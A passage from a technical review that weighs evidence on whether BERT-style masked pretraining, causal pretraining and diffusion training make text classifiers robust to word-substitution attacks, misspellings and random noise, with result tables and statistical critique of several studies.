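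Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, attacked three classifiers of Yelp reviews: a fine-tuned BERT, a smaller transformer trained from random parameters, and a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, which weighs the words before the network picks a label. They chose 100 reviews that all three classified correctly and let each attack change a single word.

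The synonym-list attack goes through the review from the first word, tries every listed synonym at each position, and stops if the label changes. The attention-based attacks replace the word with the highest or lowest attention score, trying random words from the vocabulary until one changes the label. The greedy attack blanks out each word in turn to find the one that matters most to the prediction, then tries every word in the vocabulary in its place. The table gives attack success rates.

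| | BERT | BERT-type network, no pretraining | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.7% | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| One random replacement | 0.8% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Synonym list | 6% | 15% | 27% |
| Best attention-based attack | 17% | 35% | 62% |
| Greedy attack | 52% | 53% | 79% |

Random replacement rarely succeeds against any of the three models. At face value, the architecture accounts for more than half of BERT's advantage over the LSTM under the other attacks. In the last three rows, the success rate is 12, 27 and 26 points lower against the unpretrained network than against the LSTM, and a further 9, 18 and 1 points lower against the pretrained BERT.

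With only 100 reviews, some of these gaps could be chance. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

| Gap in success rate, in points | Synonym list | Best attention-based attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM minus unpretrained network | 12 ± 11 | 27 ± 13 | 26 ± 13 |
| Unpretrained network minus BERT | 9 ± 8 | 18 ± 12 | 1 ± 14 |

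Both gaps under the synonym attack are statistically borderline. The formula assumes that each network was tested on a separate set of reviews, but all were tested on the same 100, so the true margins of error depend on how many reviews fooled both networks being compared. A gap as large as the nine points between the unpretrained network and BERT would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if every review that fooled BERT also fooled the other network, and about 8% of the time if no review fooled both. Hsieh and colleagues don't report the overlap.

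A different problem with the larger gaps is that the attacks may not be equally strong against all three networks. The LSTM's attention layer is just below the output, so a high attention score marks a word that the classifier relies on. For the two BERT-type networks, the attack used attention scores from the first layer, which is far from the output. When Hsieh and colleagues tried BERT's last layer instead, the success rate was below 10%. The attack's 17% success rate against BERT may therefore be low partly because it picked the wrong words.

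The greedy attack can put any word in the vocabulary into the review, including an antonym. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of "a good restaurant" becoming "a bad restaurant", where the classifier should change its answer. They also ran a version that picks the replacement that changes the sentence's vector least. It succeeded 50% of the time against BERT, 53% against the unpretrained network and 78% against the LSTM. Paid workers then labelled the altered reviews. Their labels matched the original ones for 68.8% of the attacks on BERT but only 52.1% of those on the LSTM, which is close to guessing. If only that share of the successes is counted as real, the rates fall to about 34% for BERT and 41% for the LSTM, and the gap between them, the largest in favour of the architecture, shrinks from 28 points to about six. This correction is crude, since the workers would have mislabelled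 some unaltered reviews too, and there are no such figures for the unpretrained network.

That leaves the synonym list as the fairest of the attacks, and its result for BERT is more certain than most attack results. The attack tries every listed synonym at every position, so it finds any single substitution from the list that changes BERT's answer. For 94 of the 100 reviews, there is none. But changing only one word is a very easy test for the classifier. TextFooler changed nearly 20 words in an average Yelp review and overturned 93% of BERT's correct predictions.

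The unpretrained network is also a poor substitute for BERT without its pretraining. Hsieh and colleagues gave it three layers instead of BERT's 12 because they had too little labelled text to train more, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the nine extra layers. Its clean accuracy was also 6.4 points below BERT's. Attacking only reviews that both classified correctly doesn't remove the effect of this gap, since the weaker classifier may have got them right by a narrower margin. The unpretrained network was harder to fool than the LSTM despite being less accurate, so accuracy can't explain that difference. This is the best evidence in the study that self-attention itself helps.

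The unpretrained network never reached satisfactory accuracy on MultiNLI, so Hsieh and colleagues attacked only BERT and the LSTM there. Attacks using the synonym list succeeded 56% of the time against BERT and 63% against the LSTM, a gap of 7 ± 14 points. As in Jin and colleagues' experiments on SNLI, BERT has no clear advantage against synonyms when classifying pairs of sentences.

### Why self-attention might contain the damage

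Hsieh and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a changed word might do less harm in a Transformer. In a self-attention layer, the word at position $i$, with vector $x_i$, gives the word at position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of learned parameters. The higher the score, the more the new vector at $i$ draws on the word at $j$. Suppose an attacker replaces the word at position $m$, which shifts its vector by $\Delta$. Every other word then has just one score that changes, and it changes by $x_i^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top}\Delta$. This is the inner product of $x_i$ with a vector that is the same for all $i$. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so for most words the product should be small. If the vectors $x_i$ are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions,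 and $\Delta$ is no longer than $\delta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|s'_{im} - s_{im}| \le \frac{C\delta}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C = \lVert W_Q\rVert\,\lVert W_K\rVert$$

In the smaller BERT, $d$ is 768, so the bound is about 28 times smaller than $C\delta$.

Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, lack this protection. The simplest kind computes $z_i = \sigma(Ax_i + Bz_{i-1})$, where $z_i$ is the network's state after word $i$, so changing a word alters the state at its own position and at every later one.

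The theorem is too narrow to answer the question. It limits the change in one layer's attention scores, but a substitution also changes the content that other words receive through attention. Hsieh and colleagues plotted how far each vector moved after a substitution and found that the change is confined to a few words after BERT's first layer but spreads over the whole sentence in later layers. The theorem also assumes that word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of trained vectors. Finally, its bound is an average over random directions, whereas an attacker searches for substitutions with unusually large effects. The theorem therefore explains why one random replacement causes BERT to misclassify a text less than 1% of the time better than it explains what happens under attack.

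They also measured how far the vectors moved, relative to their length, when the greedy attack changed one word. The average was 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for pretrained BERT. They give no figure for BERT without pretraining, so the difference could come from pretraining as easily as from self-attention.

### Reviews of other films, letters instead of phone calls

Much of pretrained Transformers' reputation for robustness comes from tests on unaltered text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained 13 models on one kind of text and tested them on another. For example, they trained on short reviews by professional critics and tested on long reviews by the public, or trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Japanese restaurants. The older models were LSTMs, convolutional networks and simple averages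 of word vectors. The pretrained ones were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

The pretrained models' scores usually fell much less. In rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's score fell by over 35% on the new kind of text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model fine-tuned only on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on more calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

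This is good evidence that pretraining helps with natural shifts, but it is little evidence about whether pretraining helps against attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left attacks out, reasoning that they often have little to do with how models perform in practice.

They reject the idea that pretrained models are more robust simply because they are more accurate, since higher accuracy doesn't reliably narrow the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar text. Model size doesn't explain the robustness either, because larger versions of BERT and ALBERT had gaps as wide as smaller ones. More varied pretraining data seemed to help, since RoBERTa did better than the larger BERT, but RoBERTa's training also differed in other ways.

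The amount of pretraining text can't fully explain the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some of the older models used GloVe word vectors, which were trained on about 840 billion tokens, against roughly 3 billion for BERT. But GloVe produces only one fixed vector per word, so an LSTM built on it has to learn from the labelled examples how words combine. The comparison shows that pretraining has to train the part of the network that processes context, but not that masking is the best way to do so, since a causal model trains the same part. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training in general may help, but they included no causal Transformer to compare with the masked models.

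Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, later fine-tuned a wider range of models, 19 in all, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. These included the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, the causal models GPT-2 and OPT, and T5, which restores missing stretches of text. On 14 common pairings of training and test sets, at least one model with over 90% accuracy on familiar text lost no more than three points on unfamiliar text. Models still did poorly on many other pairings, including nearly all of those for recognising paraphrases.

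The tests that had stopped being difficult were easy for models of several types and sizes. One example is Breaking NLI, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a single word, on which the best model scored 97.9%. If masking were the deciding factor, the encoders should have passed such a test and the causal models should have failed it.

Pretraining doesn't protect against every kind of noise. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) reused most of the models from 2020 and found that mislabeled training data hurt BERT and RoBERTa more than LSTMs, although mislabeling is a different problem from word substitution.

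### GPT-2 beside BERT

The obvious way to isolate the effect of the masking objective is to compare the smaller BERT with the smallest GPT-2, a causal Transformer of about the same size. If the denoising argument is right, noisy input should reduce BERT's performance less than GPT-2's.

Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, concluded the opposite. They compared BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on nine tasks from GLUE and altered the test texts in eight ways. They removed nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word, swapped words around, added irrelevant words, replaced about 10% of the characters, or changed the gender of words. With $m_c$ for a model's result on clean text and $m_p$ for its result on altered text, their score is

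$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{m_c - m_p}{m_c} = \frac{m_p}{m_c}$$

so a score of 0.90 means that the model kept 90% of its original performance. Of the 72 combinations of task and alteration, GPT-2 has the higher score in 40 and BERT in 19, with 13 ties. T5 came between them overall.

Dividing by the clean result favours a model whose clean result is low. The table shows some of GPT-2's wins, and its last two columns give the accuracy that each score implies.

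| Task and alteration | Clean accuracy, BERT / GPT-2 | Score, BERT | Score, GPT-2 | Accuracy after, BERT | Accuracy after, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews), characters | 93.5 / 91.3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 79% | 79% |
| MultiNLI, nouns removed | 84.1 / 81.8 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?), nouns removed | 90.8 / 87.1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 74% | 76% |
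| QQP (same question?), characters | 88.8 / 87.7 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 78% | 83% |
| RTE (does a sentence follow?), nouns removed | 64.1 / 56.7 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 54% | 57% |
| MRPC (same meaning?), characters | 83.1 / 72.1 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 36% | 70% |

GPT-2's most striking leads are on tasks that it had barely learned. On RTE, it scored 56.7% on unaltered text, where guessing would score about 50%. On MRPC, about two thirds of the sentence pairs have the same meaning, so always answering "yes" would score about 67%, and GPT-2's 70% is not much better. BERT's 36% is close to the score for always answering "no", perhaps because misspellings made the two sentences look different.

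CoLA and WNLI should not count either. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Removing the verb usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a model that changes its answer may well be right. GPT-2 has the higher score on CoLA under seven of the eight alterations. On WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles, BERT scores exactly 1.00 under all eight, which suggests that it gives much the same answer whatever the text.

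The five remaining tasks give 40 combinations. GPT-2 has the higher robustness score in 17 and BERT in 13. BERT leads in six of the eight on STS-B, which measures sentence similarity, and keeps 56% of its performance when the nouns are removed, against 48% for GPT-2. BERT also performs better on the altered text in about 36 of the 40, because it performed better on the original text. These results only weakly support the claim that GPT-2 is more robust. They don't support the denoising argument either, because BERT was trained on damaged text but doesn't lose a clearly smaller share of its performance to random damage.

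None of the alterations replaces a word with a synonym or is chosen to mislead the model. The closest to a substitution is the change of gender, which reduced either model's performance by at most 5% on any task. An actual attack gave much the same result. In experiments by Turbal and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded 59% of the time against BERT and 58% against GPT-2.

The models also differ in their pretraining text, and Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT classifiers that were already fine-tuned. They compared each layer's vectors before and after fine-tuning and found that the later layers changed most in all three models, with fewer layers affected in GPT-2 than in BERT. They did not test whether the unaffected layers provide some of the protection. If those layers do, GPT-2 would keep more of it for reasons unrelated to its pretraining.

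### Encoders that differ only in how they learned

To make this comparison possible, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) pretrained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* Within each size, the masked and causal versions had the same design and were trained on the same English web text in the same order, with 100 billion tokens in the full runs. Some models were trained only with masking, at rates of 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, some only with causal prediction, and some with causal prediction followed by masking. During fine-tuning, every model could use the text on both sides of each word, including those pretrained to use only the text to its left.

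They fine-tuned on 12 datasets with six learning rates and five random seeds, for about 15,000 runs. Models pretrained with masking were generally better at classifying texts and answering questions. Causal models matched or beat them at labelling individual words, for example as names, and learned faster early in pretraining. With the same computing budget, using the first quarter for causal prediction and the rest for masking gave better results than masking alone.

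All of these results are on unaltered text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues call masking essential for "robust performance across all tasks", meaning that it does well on many kinds of task. They didn't test it with attacks or added noise. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds of the same order for the two objectives when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, but the proof doesn't cover altered words either.

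They released every model and the code, so others could run the missing test with fairly little compute. Their 12 datasets include SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Researchers could fine-tune the masked and causal models on it with the same recipe and run TextFooler on all 1,821 test sentences, as Wang and Lin did. At about 90 queries per sentence, the attack would require about 164,000 short classifications per model. If accuracy under attack were around 7%, as it was for BERT and RoBERTa, a difference of two points between the models would exceed sampling error.

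The mixed models would allow a more interesting test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the steps spent on causal prediction. If training a model to restore masked words protects a classifier, accuracy under attack should rise with the share of steps spent on masking. The four masking rates would also allow a test of this kind.

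Even this experiment would leave some doubt. During pretraining, the causal models could use only the text to the left, so the objective and the direction of reading changed together. A causal model might do badly under attack merely because it wasn't pretrained to use the text on the right. In the masked models' pretraining, a mask symbol always replaced the hidden word, so the experiment wouldn't test whether pretraining on wrong words improves robustness more. Each setting also has only one pretraining run. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a 210-million-parameter model outscored a 610-million-parameter one on one group of tasks, and they attributed this to chance differences between runs. Such differences could also produce a two-point gap in robustness.

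### Diffusion models under random noise

Masked diffusion models have been trained far more than BERT to restore text. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, July 2026) compared two of them with causal models of the same size. It paired the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA with Meta's LLaMA-3, and the 7-billion-parameter Dream with Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These models write answers instead of choosing labels, so the tests were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge).

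The noise affected the whole prompt, including the instructions and the answer choices. Five kinds of noise altered characters, for example by swapping neighbouring letters or substituting look-alikes from other alphabets, each at four rates. Four kinds altered words by deleting, shuffling or repeating them, or by replacing them with random synonyms, each at three rates. Only three of the 32 conditions therefore involve synonyms. Yadav and colleagues used 200 questions per condition and measured what share of its accuracy on clean prompts each model lost.

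| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy with noise | Average share lost | Conditions in which the diffusion model lost less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaDA | 18.5% | 12.8% | 31.9% | 88% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 54.5% | 32.3% | 40.8% | |
| | Dream | 22.0% | 14.4% | 34.5% | 41% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | |
| GSM8K | LLaDA | 62.5% | 43.4% | 30.6% | 91% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 46.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% | |
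| | Dream | 19.0% | 12.1% | 37.4% | 34% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 82.5% | 56.8% | 31.5% | |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaDA | 86.0% | 64.3% | 25.2% | 88% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 84.0% | 54.2% | 35.4% | |
| | Dream | 81.5% | 64.9% | 20.4% | 47% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 90.0% | 72.0% | 20.0% | |

The science questions give the fairest comparison of LLaDA and LLaMA-3, because the two models score only two points apart without noise. With noise, LLaDA is ten points ahead. Its win on the trivia questions is much weaker evidence, because it answered few of them correctly even without noise.

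Dream shows no such advantage. It lost a significantly larger share than Qwen2.5 on the mathematics problems, and the difference on the other two tasks was indistinguishable from zero. Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise depends on the particular trained model and doesn't follow from the diffusion objective.

That seems right, though neither pair isolates the effect of the objective. LLaDA and LLaMA-3 come from different developers and were trained on different text, so LLaDA's lead could be due to its data. Dream and Qwen2.5 are a closer match, because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's parameters and then trained the model to restore masked words. Dream's failure to improve on Qwen2.5 is therefore stronger evidence against the masking objective than LLaDA's lead is for it. But Dream may have kept much of what Qwen2.5 learned from causal training, and a diffusion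 model trained from scratch on Qwen2.5's data might have done better.

All that practice might not help, because an altered word in the input is not masked. When LLaDA or Dream answers a question, the input is the prompt followed by a row of mask symbols, and the model fills in only the masks. It never corrects a misspelt word in the question, and it conditions every step of the answer on that word. A BERT classifier is in a similar position, since a review contains no mask symbols and the classifier isn't asked to replace any words.

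Yadav and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal vectors contain information about the damage. Using 100 texts, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate damaged tokens from undamaged ones based on the vectors from 17 layers of each model. At the best layer, the probes were right between 93.8% and 98.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They worked about equally well on the causal models, so training on masks isn't what makes the damage detectable.

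Yadav and colleagues infer from this that the models represent the damage but fail to discount it when they generate the answer. The probes show only that the information is present, not that the model could use it, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The result is also unlikely to carry over to synonym attacks. The probes had to detect swapped letters, look-alike characters and the effects of deleted words. A substitute like "lengthy" for "tedious" is harder to detect than a misspelling like "teh" because it is an ordinary word.

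Their last experiment tried to use the diffusion model's restoring ability to repair the prompt. A procedure flagged suspicious tokens and replaced them with mask symbols, which the model filled in before answering. None of the five versions of this procedure improved accuracy consistently. Over two tasks and two kinds of typing error, accuracy averaged 25.1% without repair and between 22.0% and 24.5% with the three versions reported in detail. The few individual gains were at most three questions in 200.

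Yadav and colleagues take this as support for their view that the problem is in how the models write the answer. But the repairs seem to have failed earlier, at finding the damaged tokens. The model gave even tokens like "teh" a probability close to 1, so its scores couldn't be used to flag them. An outside spell-checker flagged correct names and mathematical variables, and the model then invented replacements for them. A fairer test would have masked only the damaged tokens, and the probes might have been used to find them, since they could do so more than 93% of the time.

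## Does practice on random masks prepare a model for chosen words?

One premise of the denoising argument is that a substituted word is a kind of corruption, so practice at undoing other kinds should help with it. BERT's pretraining and TextFooler alter a similar share of a text, but they have little else in common:

| | BERT's pretraining | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Share altered | 13.5% of tokens | 6% to 22% of words, depending on the task |
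| Sign of the damage | A mask symbol in eight of nine altered places | None |
| Position | Random | Words the classifier relies on most |
| Replacement | Mask symbol or random token | Near-synonym chosen to mislead the classifier |
| What the model has to do | Name the original word | Keep the same label |

A mask symbol shows BERT which position to fill and has no meaning that could mislead the model. When an attacker changes "tedious" to "lengthy", nothing marks the change, and "lengthy" adds a milder meaning to the sentence.

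BERT does get a little practice with unmarked wrong words, since its training replaces 1.5% of tokens at random. But this practice teaches a network to distrust words that don't fit their context, and a good synonym does fit. Where BERT has to predict a token that it can already see, the token is equally likely to be the original or a random draw from a vocabulary of 30,000. If the context gives a word $w$ a probability of $p$, the chance that $w$ is the original is

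$$P(\text{original} \mid w) = \frac{p}{p + 1/30{,}000}$$

If the rest of a review gives "lengthy" a probability of 1%, a perfectly trained BERT should assign a 99.7% probability that it is the word the reviewer wrote. If "apple" has a probability of one in a million in "my dog is apple", BERT should assign a 3% probability that it is the original word. More training on this task would therefore not teach BERT to treat a well-chosen synonym as a likely substitution.

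The loss also trains the network to distinguish words that a classifier must treat alike, such as "tedious" and "lengthy" in a film review. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* that other words would often fit well in place of the hidden one, which makes the hidden words unreliable as correct answers.

Random placement also makes the task easier. In "A dull script, a wooden cast and two tedious hours", three words express the opinion. BERT's training selects each word with a probability of 15%, so it selects all three about once in 300 times, and some evidence of the opinion nearly always remains. An attacker can choose to replace all three.

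### TextFooler at random positions

To measure how much the choice of position matters, Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with a version of TextFooler that picked positions at random instead of ranking words by importance, while changing the same share of words.

| Task | Words changed | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random positions | Accuracy, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 16.7% | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
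| AG News | 22.0% | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

When the attack replaced words at random positions, it overturned 21%, 14% and 34% of BERT's correct predictions on the three tasks. When it chose the positions, it overturned 87%, 87% and 96%. Random changes had the most effect on SNLI, probably because its sentences are so short that even a random choice often hits an important word.

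This control randomized only the positions. TextFooler still searched up to 50 candidates at each position for the most damaging one, so randomly chosen synonyms should do less harm than the table shows. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, a single random replacement almost never changed BERT's prediction.

BERT can therefore cope with many altered words, as the denoising argument predicts, but mostly when the important words are left unchanged. Masked-word practice may be one reason, but the control can't confirm this because Jin and colleagues ran it only on BERT. An LSTM might also do much better when the altered words are picked at random.

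### Misspellings

Misspellings avoid one objection to synonym attacks, that a substitute may change the correct label. A reader who sees "inspird" in a review knows the reviewer meant "inspire", so the opinion stays the same.

Misspellings cause a different problem for BERT. Its vocabulary has no token for "inspird", so the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the word into "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which relates to inspiration. BERT's pretraining does little to prepare it for this, because it replaces one token with one other token, whereas a misspelling often replaces a familiar token with several unrelated ones and shifts the rest of the text to later positions.

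*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT on film-review sentences with up to ten typing errors each. The errors included extra, missing and swapped characters, slips to a neighbouring key, and common misspellings. The attack either picked words at random or used BERT's gradients to find those with the most or least influence on the loss. It tried several errors in each word and succeeded as soon as one changed the label.

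| Errors allowed | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

As with TextFooler, the choice of word matters a great deal. A single error in the most influential word lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, against about seven for a random word. (The paper also gives 70.3% for the first result.) At ten errors, random choice lowers accuracy more, because it reaches new words while the gradient method keeps returning to words it has already misspelt. The 39.3% is below what guessing would score, so searching for a harmful error adds a lot even when the words are random.

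Of the types of error, extra letters did the least damage and slips to a neighbouring key, such as "0wn" for "own", did the most. Extra letters were perhaps less harmful because they often leave most of the word's tokens intact, as when "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s". On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, one error in an influential word of the question reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 23.6%. Even an error in the least influential word reduced it to 41.8%, so a misspelling that hardly affects one task can badly affect another.

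People noticed the more harmful errors less often. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds to look for errors in each of 100 sentences. When each sentence had up to five errors, people noticed something wrong in about 19 of the sentences with errors in influential words and 41 of those with errors in uninfluential words. The uninfluential words were often very common ones, in which readers easily spot errors such as "ut's" for "it's".

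The experiment can't show whether BERT handles misspellings worse than older networks do. Sun and colleagues gave the same sentences to two recurrent networks, and one error lowered the networks' accuracy by only about six points. But the errors had been chosen to mislead BERT, and errors chosen to mislead one network usually lower the accuracy of others less. One of the recurrent networks also took each word's characters as input. It scored less than a point higher than the other after one error, so the benefit of using characters is unclear here.

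### Moving the word vectors during pretraining

If random masks are too unlike an attack, researchers can add harder distortions to pretraining. One approach keeps the words the same but shifts their vectors in the direction that most disrupts the model's predictions. Computing a harmful direction from the gradients is much faster than trying out substitute words.

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft call their version ALUM. Let $x$ be the word vectors of a text, $f$ the network's predictions, $y$ the correct answers and $\ell$ the loss. ALUM trains the network to minimise

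$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\delta}\, \ell(f(x+\delta), f(x))$$

The first term is the usual loss for restoring words. The second measures how much the network's predictions change under the small shift $\delta$ that changes them most, and training reduces that change. It compares the shifted prediction with the network's prediction before the shift instead of the hidden word, since the hidden word may be only one of several good answers. In pretraining, $\alpha$ is 10, which gives the second term a large weight.

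Liu and colleagues trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps, then with ALUM for another 500,000. They compared it with a BERT that had only ordinary training but used about the same total computing time. This comparison is useful because any extra training might improve a model.

| Test | Standard BERT | BERT, longer ordinary training | BERT with ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, unaltered | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
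| SQuAD with a misleading sentence added (AddSent) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| MultiNLI, unaltered | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, and the others are accuracies. ANLI contains sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of several continuations of a text. ALUM beat the longer-trained BERT in every comparison, and its lead on SQuAD grew from 1.2 points on ordinary passages to 4.2 on the misleading ones.

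None of these tests involves a search for words that mislead the model being tested. The examples existed before ALUM did, and a model can do better on them just by understanding language better. ALUM also shifts each coordinate of a vector by at most 0.00001, whereas using a synonym replaces the whole vector. In Wang and Lin's tests, similar shifts during fine-tuning helped BERT only a little against TextFooler.

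Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, argue that such methods often find the wrong shifts. On some tasks, the shifts caused errors in the final output layer but hardly changed the contextual representations beneath it, so training against them improved the network little. Fine-tuning BERT this way lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag from 39.4% to 36.0%.

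Their method, CreAT, looks for shifts that disturb both parts of the network:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; D\big[q(y \mid x),\, p(y \mid x+\delta)\big] - \tau\, S\big[h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here $D$ measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, and $S$ is the cosine similarity between the contextual representations $h$ before and after the shift. Subtracting $S$ favours shifts that change the representations, and $\tau$ sets the weight of $S$. Training then weights the original and shifted texts equally.

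Wu and colleagues trained one copy of BERT with CreAT and another, as a control, with ordinary masked-word pretraining, each for 100,000 more steps. They then fine-tuned both models normally and tested them on the development set of Adversarial GLUE, the benchmark of altered texts with human-checked labels.

| Task | BERT | More masked-word training | CreAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32.3 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
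| QQP | 50.8 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| QNLI | 40.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 32.6 | 27.6 | 36.0 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 19.3 | 20.8 | 22.0 |
| RTE | 37.0 | 45.9 | 45.2 |
| Average | 35.4 | 36.4 | 39.1 |

The middle column directly tests the denoising argument. More masked-word training raised the average by one point, but only because of RTE. Without RTE, the average falls from 35.0 to 34.5. BERT had already done a lot of this training, and those earlier steps could have helped, but these results show no sign that adding more makes it more robust.

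CreAT beat the control on five of the six tests, including SST-2, so its training gave some protection against alterations it never included, such as changed words and typing errors. But an average of 39.1 is still very low. With the much stronger DeBERTa, CreAT raised the average on the test set from 59.1 to 61.1. Gains on SST-2, QQP and QNLI outweighed losses on MultiNLI and RTE. The texts were again fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well CreAT would do against an attacker who chose words specifically to fool it.

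### Training on altered words

Other researchers put changed words into pretraining and replaced the loss. Instead of asking the network to restore the original word, they asked it to give the altered text nearly the same vector as the original. This method, contrastive learning, also pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart, since a network could otherwise succeed by giving every text the same vector. If $z$ is the vector of a text, $z'$ the vector of its altered copy and $z_k$ the vectors of the copy and a number of other texts, the loss is

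$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z')/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)}$$

If the similarity to the copy is 0.9, the similarity to each of two other texts is 0.1, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.34. If a changed word reduces the similarity to the copy to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.64. A robust classifier needs this similarity to stay high when words change, and this loss rewards that more directly than the masked-word loss does.

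*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* takes a BERT already pretrained in the normal way and trains it further on adversarial word substitutions. A fast search finds the word with the most influence on the contrastive loss, uses BERT to generate replacements and discards those that are too dissimilar. It keeps the replacement that moves the text's vector furthest in the direction that increases the loss, then repeats the process with another word. The search needs no labels, so it can run on any text. After this training, BERT is fine-tuned as usual.

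The table gives success rates for three attacks that the training didn't use.

| Training | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: PWWS | AG News: BAE | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: PWWS | IMDB: BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 87.6% | 63.6% | 17.9% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 54.0% |
| Contrastive, paraphrases | 84.6% | 63.1% | 17.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% | 52.0% |
| Contrastive, chosen words | 80.7% | 55.9% | 14.1% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 48.0% |
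| Contrastive, chosen words, texts from DBpedia | 84.0% | 60.4% | 16.3% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 25.1% | 26.1% | 10.7% | 75.3% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| Contrastive, chosen words, then adversarial fine-tuning | 23.5% | 24.7% | 9.7% | 74.4% | 77.6% | 31.8% |

The paraphrases came from translating each text into another language and back. Training on them helped less than training on chosen words under every attack, so training on changes that resemble an attack does seem to prepare a model better. The improvement from chosen words also carries over to attacks with different search methods. However, all of these attacks replace words with supposed synonyms, and the training filtered its replacements with the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses.

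Two other results make the method look less useful as general pretraining. Most of the benefit disappeared when the unlabelled texts came from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, instead of the news items or film reviews that the classifier would later handle. With DBpedia texts, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB fell by only three points. Adversarial fine-tuning, which alters the labelled texts while the classifier learns from them, reduced success rates far more on its own than contrastive pretraining did. Combining the two lowered the rates by at most another 3.3 points.

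On AG News, the average distance between the vectors for a text and its altered version fell from 2.4 to 1.8 with contrastive pretraining and to 0.7 with adversarial fine-tuning, which is consistent with these results.

### Random words against synonyms

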